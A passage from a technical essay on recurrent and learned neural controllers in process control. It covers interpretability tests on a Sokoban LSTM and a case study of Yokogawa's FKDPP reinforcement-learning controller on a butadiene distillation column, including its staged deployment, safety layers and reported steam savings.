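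Fixing the LSTM's forget gate at its average value lowered performance by only 2.66 per cent, even though the gate is designed to control memory. The network carried its plans forward mostly by other means, so it is risky to infer a component's function from its design.

The explanation is still incomplete. Values calculated from a linear function of objects and future moves had a correlation of 66.4 per cent with the actual values in the box-movement channels. The correlation was 48.0 per cent in channels that combine several directions, not much above the 40.2 per cent in channels without a label. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because their simple function omits rejected plans and gradual changes.

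### A convincing story is not yet evidence

Anyone watching a network run can almost always find a neuron whose activity seems meaningful. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018), a paper on a precursor of the steering network, assigns one group of neurons to keeping a pendulum from falling left and another to keeping it from falling right. It illustrates these roles with activity from one successful run. A neuron could show the same activity without affecting the pendulum, and even a correct account of one run does not predict the next. A sceptical engineer could reasonably conclude that such accounts cannot be used to predict how the controller will behave.

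The two-unit network shows why this criticism is serious and how to answer it. Units a and b almost always have the same sign, so either could be mistaken for the memory. Suppose both are positive and we set b to −0.63. Four steps later, b is back at 0.61 and a has not moved. If we set a to −0.86, both units become negative and stay there. Unit a is therefore the memory and b follows it, which we could not have learned by observing undisturbed runs at rest.

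An intervention can therefore refute a false explanation, and the Sokoban tests show that this is feasible in a network with thousands of hidden numbers. But interventions can push a network into states that never occur in use, so Taufeeque and colleagues recomputed values from the current image instead of setting them to zero. Removing a neuron may also have no visible effect because another one does the same job.

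A causal test covers only the situations in which someone runs it. A success rate of 86.3 per cent is good evidence that box-movement channels influence the next move, but the intervention still failed in about one case in seven. A rare combination of inputs could also make the network act in a way that the explanation does not account for.

### What an engineer can do with an explanation

Readable internals are most useful for diagnosing faults. If a controller opens a valve unexpectedly, an engineer who knows that unit a stores the last sharp movement can check whether that unit switched wrongly. The Sokoban analysis found a subtler problem in a network whose training penalised every move: its plan channels do not represent a path's length. The network usually takes short paths only because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. An engineer could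 look for a similar gap between what a controller's training rewarded and what the controller computes.

The case that operators would accept such a network is weaker, because the steering and Sokoban experiments did not study operators. A label on a hidden unit is unlikely to help an operator unless it refers to something on the control panel. Distance from the lane centre meets that condition better than most labels. A clear explanation could also persuade operators to trust a controller that is wrong.

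For a safety case, the Sokoban figures illustrate TR 5469's warning about unexplained processing elsewhere in a network. Even in the Sokoban network, 21 of 96 channels have no label, and erasing the memory of the channels outside the plan still caused a 10.5 per cent loss. Process engineers would probably find it harder to label the hidden units of an LSTM that models a reactor, because those units are not laid out like a map of the plant.

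An explanation can still help indirectly, by suggesting what to test or prove. An engineer who knows that unit a is a memory might ask which inputs can never erase it. If a is at least 0.5 and u is at least −0.2, the next value of a is at least tanh(0.55), which is just above 0.5. The same bound then applies at every later step, so no sequence of such inputs can erase the memory that the valve last opened. This is an invariant like those used to verify RNNs without a time limit, and its proof remains valid even if the engineer's explanation of the unit is wrong.

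## A learned controller in routine use at a chemical plant

Nearly all the controllers discussed so far ran in simulation. A learned controller has set two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since January 2022, except during shutdowns. ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, runs the plant, and the automation company Yokogawa supplied the controller, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). FKDPP is not a recurrent network, but its history shows what evidence one plant operator accepted without a published proof.

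### Two valves and a changing supply of heat

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Its heat comes partly from steam and partly from other processes' waste heat. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* explains that waste heat is cheap but its supply varies, and that rain or cold can upset the column. If the liquid level in the column fluctuates, the product may miss its specification.

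Operators used to adjust the two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored trade article. The plant was already highly automated with MPC and PID control. PID is a standard feedback rule that responds to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. In Yokogawa's customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff said they had tried and failed to automate these two valves with conventional and advanced process control.

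### A kernel method without a hidden state

FKDPP uses reinforcement learning. Yokogawa developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology from a method for training robots with many joints. The original paper, *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018), names its three ingredients in the title:

- A kernel measures how similar the present situation is to stored ones. The controller scores each possible action by a weighted sum of these similarities.
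- The factorial part splits one large choice into several small ones. If ten valves have five positions each, there are almost ten million combinations but only fifty individual positions.
- Dynamic policy programming limits how far each update moves the policy from the previous one, which keeps learning stable when there are few trials.

Suppose a kernel controller for the water tank has stored only two situations, one at 1.0 m, where opening the valve scored +1, and one at 1.4 m, where it scored −1. The similarity of two levels is e^(−(difference/0.2)²), with the difference in metres. At 1.1 m the similarities to the stored levels are 0.78 and 0.11, so opening the valve scores 0.78 − 0.11 = 0.67. At 1.3 m it scores −0.67. At 2.0 m, with the water at the rim, both similarities are almost zero, so the controller has almost no basis for choosing an action. An engineer can list the stored cases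 behind any action, which is an advantage over an LSTM, but far from those cases the controller needs outside protection as much as a network does.

None of the three ingredients carries a hidden state from one step to the next. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) describes a successor that replaces the kernel with a faster approximation, and it has no hidden state either. The deployed controller might receive past measurements as inputs, as an NNARX network does, but that would not make it recurrent. The controller's record on the column is therefore evidence about how to introduce a learned controller, but not about how RNNs behave.

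### From simulator to direct control

The project began in August 2020. Yokogawa (2022) and Control Global describe four stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column from design information and plant data, and FKDPP learned on it by trial and error. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), a Yokogawa consultant discusses the method, which the magazine credits with learning in only 30 trials.
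2. They checked the result against past and live plant data. They asked whether it was stable, what it did when problems occurred and whether veteran operators agreed with it. If they could not explain its behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommended valve settings and typed in the ones they accepted.
4. On 17 January 2022 FKDPP took direct control, and it ran for 35 days, or 840 hours.

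The checks on past data could show what FKDPP would recommend but not how the column would respond, because the recorded column had been running on the operators' settings. The simulator did respond to FKDPP's settings, but it was only as accurate as the engineers' model of the column. The real column first responded to FKDPP's choices during the six months when operators typed in its settings. At four adjustments an hour, they would have reviewed about 17,500 recommendations in that time. Operators could not review the tank controller's choices this way because its steps are only ten seconds long.

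The 35-day run needed no manual takeover, and all the product met its specification. In Yokogawa's customer story, a manager recalls that operators phoned him several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The earlier screening for unexplained behaviour had evidently not removed every surprise, and the run was uninterrupted partly because nervous staff chose not to intervene.

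After a maintenance shutdown, the test resumed and continued for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. In March 2023 the two companies announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt FKDPP. At a Yokogawa conference in 2026, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said FKDPP had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

The companies' accounts differ on one piece of evidence for robustness. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. The customer story says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. These may be different shutdowns, but either way the four-year record covers at least two versions of the controller.

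Four years is about 35,000 hours. Even if a single version had run for all that time without a break or a failure, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that failures occur less often than once in about 11,700 hours, or 16 months. That is good evidence that the controller is useful, but it falls far short of the earlier example of a safety target, one failure in 100,000 hours.

### The layers around the controller

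ENEOS Materials did not rely on FKDPP for safety, in line with the independent protection layers that safety standards favour. Rule-based limits restricted what FKDPP could do, and it worked through the plant's existing distributed control system (DCS), the computers that run the whole production process. The DCS alarms, the emergency shutdown equipment and the interlocks, which block an action unless set conditions hold, all stayed active. Operators could switch FKDPP off and return to normal DCS operation, and the companies had planned how to respond if it malfunctioned.

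Such limits also compensate for a weakness of reinforcement learning. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints a major remaining challenge for the method in process control.

The companies assessed FKDPP using a Japanese government guideline on AI reliability in plants. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, a later edition explains how such an assessment fits with HAZOP and FMEA, two established methods of hazard analysis. The published example for this column, in the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), sets two requirements for avoiding risk, neither of which demands robustness in the Milan group's sense. The outputs must stay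 within a range that matches the equipment's safe operating limits, and the accuracy of the recommended settings must stay above a certain level.

The same document describes another AI system, by ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks, that sends its outputs directly to a plant. That system must also indicate when the plant leaves the range covered by the system's training data. The entry for the butadiene column has no such requirement, perhaps because the operator still made every decision in 2021. Adding one would have been sensible once FKDPP took direct control.

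The assessment was not fully independent. Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa, who proposed the project, and Masataka Masutani of the rubber company had worked together on the committee that wrote the guideline. They knew its requirements well but wanted the test to succeed. The ministry that commissioned the guideline also subsidised the test.

### Forty per cent less steam than manual control

Yokogawa, the vendor, and its customer ENEOS Materials report that FKDPP reduced steam use and CO₂ emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control. The figures were not independently measured. A footnote to the 2023 announcement gives the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the percentage may not apply to all the steam the column uses. The CO₂ figure follows from the steam figure and is not a separate result.

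The comparison does not show how FKDPP would perform against a well-tuned MPC. Operators adjusted the valves every 15 minutes and said they could not operate both at once, so any automatic controller that coordinated the two valves might have saved part of the steam. The failed attempts with advanced process control suggest that a conventional MPC would have struggled, but the companies have not published what they tried. They could settle the question by running FKDPP and a nonlinear MPC, perhaps with an RNN as its model, on the same simulator and then on the column.

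The current controller keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target, but the plant's staff would like to keep it within 2 per cent.

### Can safeguards replace guarantees?

FKDPP has run the column for years, although the companies have published no bound on its outputs and no stability proof. The plant can be safe without these guarantees if its limits, interlocks and shutdown equipment stop every dangerous sequence in time. But interlocks do not keep the butadiene pure or save steam, and ENEOS Materials relies on testing and experience for both.

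This column may have been unusually forgiving. People had managed it with one adjustment every 15 minutes, so they probably had time to notice and correct a bad setting, whereas an operator of the two-metre tank would have only minutes to react. They could also review FKDPP's recommendations for months before giving it control, and if they switched it off, they could return to a manual method that had worked for years.

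Yokogawa's second large installation suggests that slowness may not have been essential. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several FKDPP controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* calls this one of the most dynamic sections of such a plant. It reports preliminary savings of 10 to 15 per cent in both steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent in power. However, it gives no time scale for "dynamic", and Yokogawa again trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them step by step and kept the existing interlocks.

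Separate protection therefore looks more important to these successes than the plants' slowness. Both plants had it, so they provide no evidence of what would happen without it. Safeguards can probably replace guarantees about the controller where they act fast enough and the plant has a usable fallback. A reactor that runs away within seconds, or a plant that nobody can operate by hand, would need stronger evidence about the controller.

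The fallback to manual control can also deteriorate, because an operator who joined ENEOS Materials after 2022 may have little practice in adjusting the two valves. The CISA guidance warns of this loss of skill. Regular periods of manual operation would preserve the skill but use some extra steam.

### Neural models since the 1990s

Yokogawa called the 2022 run a world first, based on its own survey of cases in which AI directly changes a chemical plant's inputs. Neural networks had already entered industrial MPC in the 1990s, but as models of the plant. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks* (Piche et al., 2000) describes one such industrial design. A neural network learned from past data where the plant settles for given inputs, and simple linear equations described how the plant gets there, so the network itself needed no memory.

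Himmelblau (2008) reviewed his experience with neural networks in chemical engineering and judged that they had secured a niche in modelling. In *Recurrent Neural Network based MPC for Process Industries*, Lanzetti and colleagues (2019) proposed using a recurrent network as the model in model predictive control. Industry therefore had decades of experience with neural networks when Bonassi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that three issues were holding back RNNs, but much of that experience was with simpler kinds.

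### Where recurrent networks run today

Much of the recent work on RNNs in control loops is still done in simulation. In the simulations in *Data-Driven Greenhouse Climate Regulation in Lettuce Cultivation*, humidity violations fell from 54.77 per cent with a conventional MPC to 17.71 per cent with an LSTM model and 15.45 per cent with a GRU. The conventional MPC's high violation rate makes it a weak baseline. The training data were also simulated, using twenty years of Dutch weather records, because few real datasets include the weather, the control inputs and the indoor climate together.

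Laboratory rigs are a step closer to production. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a GRU on measurements from a rig that uses electric heaters to imitate a small nuclear reactor. The network predicts future temperatures and the control actions needed to meet demand. Its typical temperature error was 1.42 K, not much more than the 1 K uncertainty of the rig's fluid thermometers. A separate industrial controller still handles the essential safety interlocks.

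It is often unclear what kind of AI a production plant uses. CemNet's *Nippon Steel plant boosts efficiency with ABB automation* describes a cement works in Muroran, Japan, where MPC and AI run the kiln automatically more than 90 per cent of the time. The system reduced heat consumption by 2.2 per cent and operator interventions by about 80 per cent. The article does not specify the type of AI, so it may or may not be a recurrent network.

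At other companies, models advise operators, who decide what to change. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes models at sites in Germany and Belgium that combine machine learning with known thermodynamics and reaction rates. The models draw on more than a million precomputed simulations, and operators review the recommendations before changing anything. In one distillation process, daily steam use fell by an average of 6 per cent after a dashboard based on such a model came into use. Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced a separate pilot in Singapore, in which deep-learning models advise operators but do not control the plant. The companies will review the results before deciding on any further use.

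None of these accounts documents an RNN that sets the inputs of a production plant. Some commercial products may well contain an undocumented one, since vendors have little reason to publish their designs. But a claim that RNNs are established in closed-loop industrial control should be supported by at least one named plant.

### Obstacles that a proof would not remove

An RNN model needs recordings that cover the conditions in which the controller will use it. Plants often have too few, because operators try to keep the process close to one operating point. Deliberately varying the inputs produces better data but may spoil the product. A simulator avoids that risk, as at ENEOS Materials, but someone has to build it and keep it accurate.

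The learning method also takes work to set up. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* notes that much of the time needed to get such an algorithm working goes into trial-and-error tuning. Yokogawa's consultant says a whole deployment typically takes one to two years, and the butadiene project took a year and a half, including the 35-day test. Learning in 30 trials saves only a small part of that time.

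The retirement of experienced operators, which Masutani describes as a problem for the petrochemical industry, is a reason to automate, but automating also requires skilled staff. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi says that people without AI expertise can create a controller with one of the company's products. The butadiene project still required weekly meetings, daily comments on plant data and operators who knew the column well enough to judge the recommendations. Tanoguchi also says that many people doubt AI's ability and that the industry needs guidelines from third parties.

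The available survey figures measure expectations better than adoption. In Yokogawa's 2021 survey of 534 decision makers at 390 manufacturers, 42 per cent expected AI for process optimisation to have a significant effect on industrial autonomy within three years. *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations* (van der Bijl, 2023), also from Yokogawa, cites expert estimates that more than 65 per cent of control loops underperform and up to 30 per cent run in manual mode. Tanoguchi estimates that 50 to 70 per cent of control points run automatically, but says he has no accurate figures.

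If these estimates are roughly right, many plants could gain more from retuning ordinary controllers than from training an RNN. ENEOS Materials chose its column on this basis and kept PID and advanced process control wherever they worked well.

The gain over a good linear MPC may also be too small to pay for the work. Suppose a column uses €1 million of steam a year and replacing manual control saves 40 per cent of that, or €400,000 a year. If a linear MPC already achieves most of this saving and an RNN saves another 2 per cent of the original bill, the extra €20,000 a year would not cover an engineer's pay for the one or two years of development. None of the production accounts above reports how much its AI gained over a well-tuned linear MPC, so the real figure for these plants is unknown.

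The work continues after installation, because a change to the plant or the product may require a new model and new tests. When Yokogawa interviewed the staff at Yokkaichi, they were already working on another version of FKDPP and planned to go back to the current one if the new one did not work.
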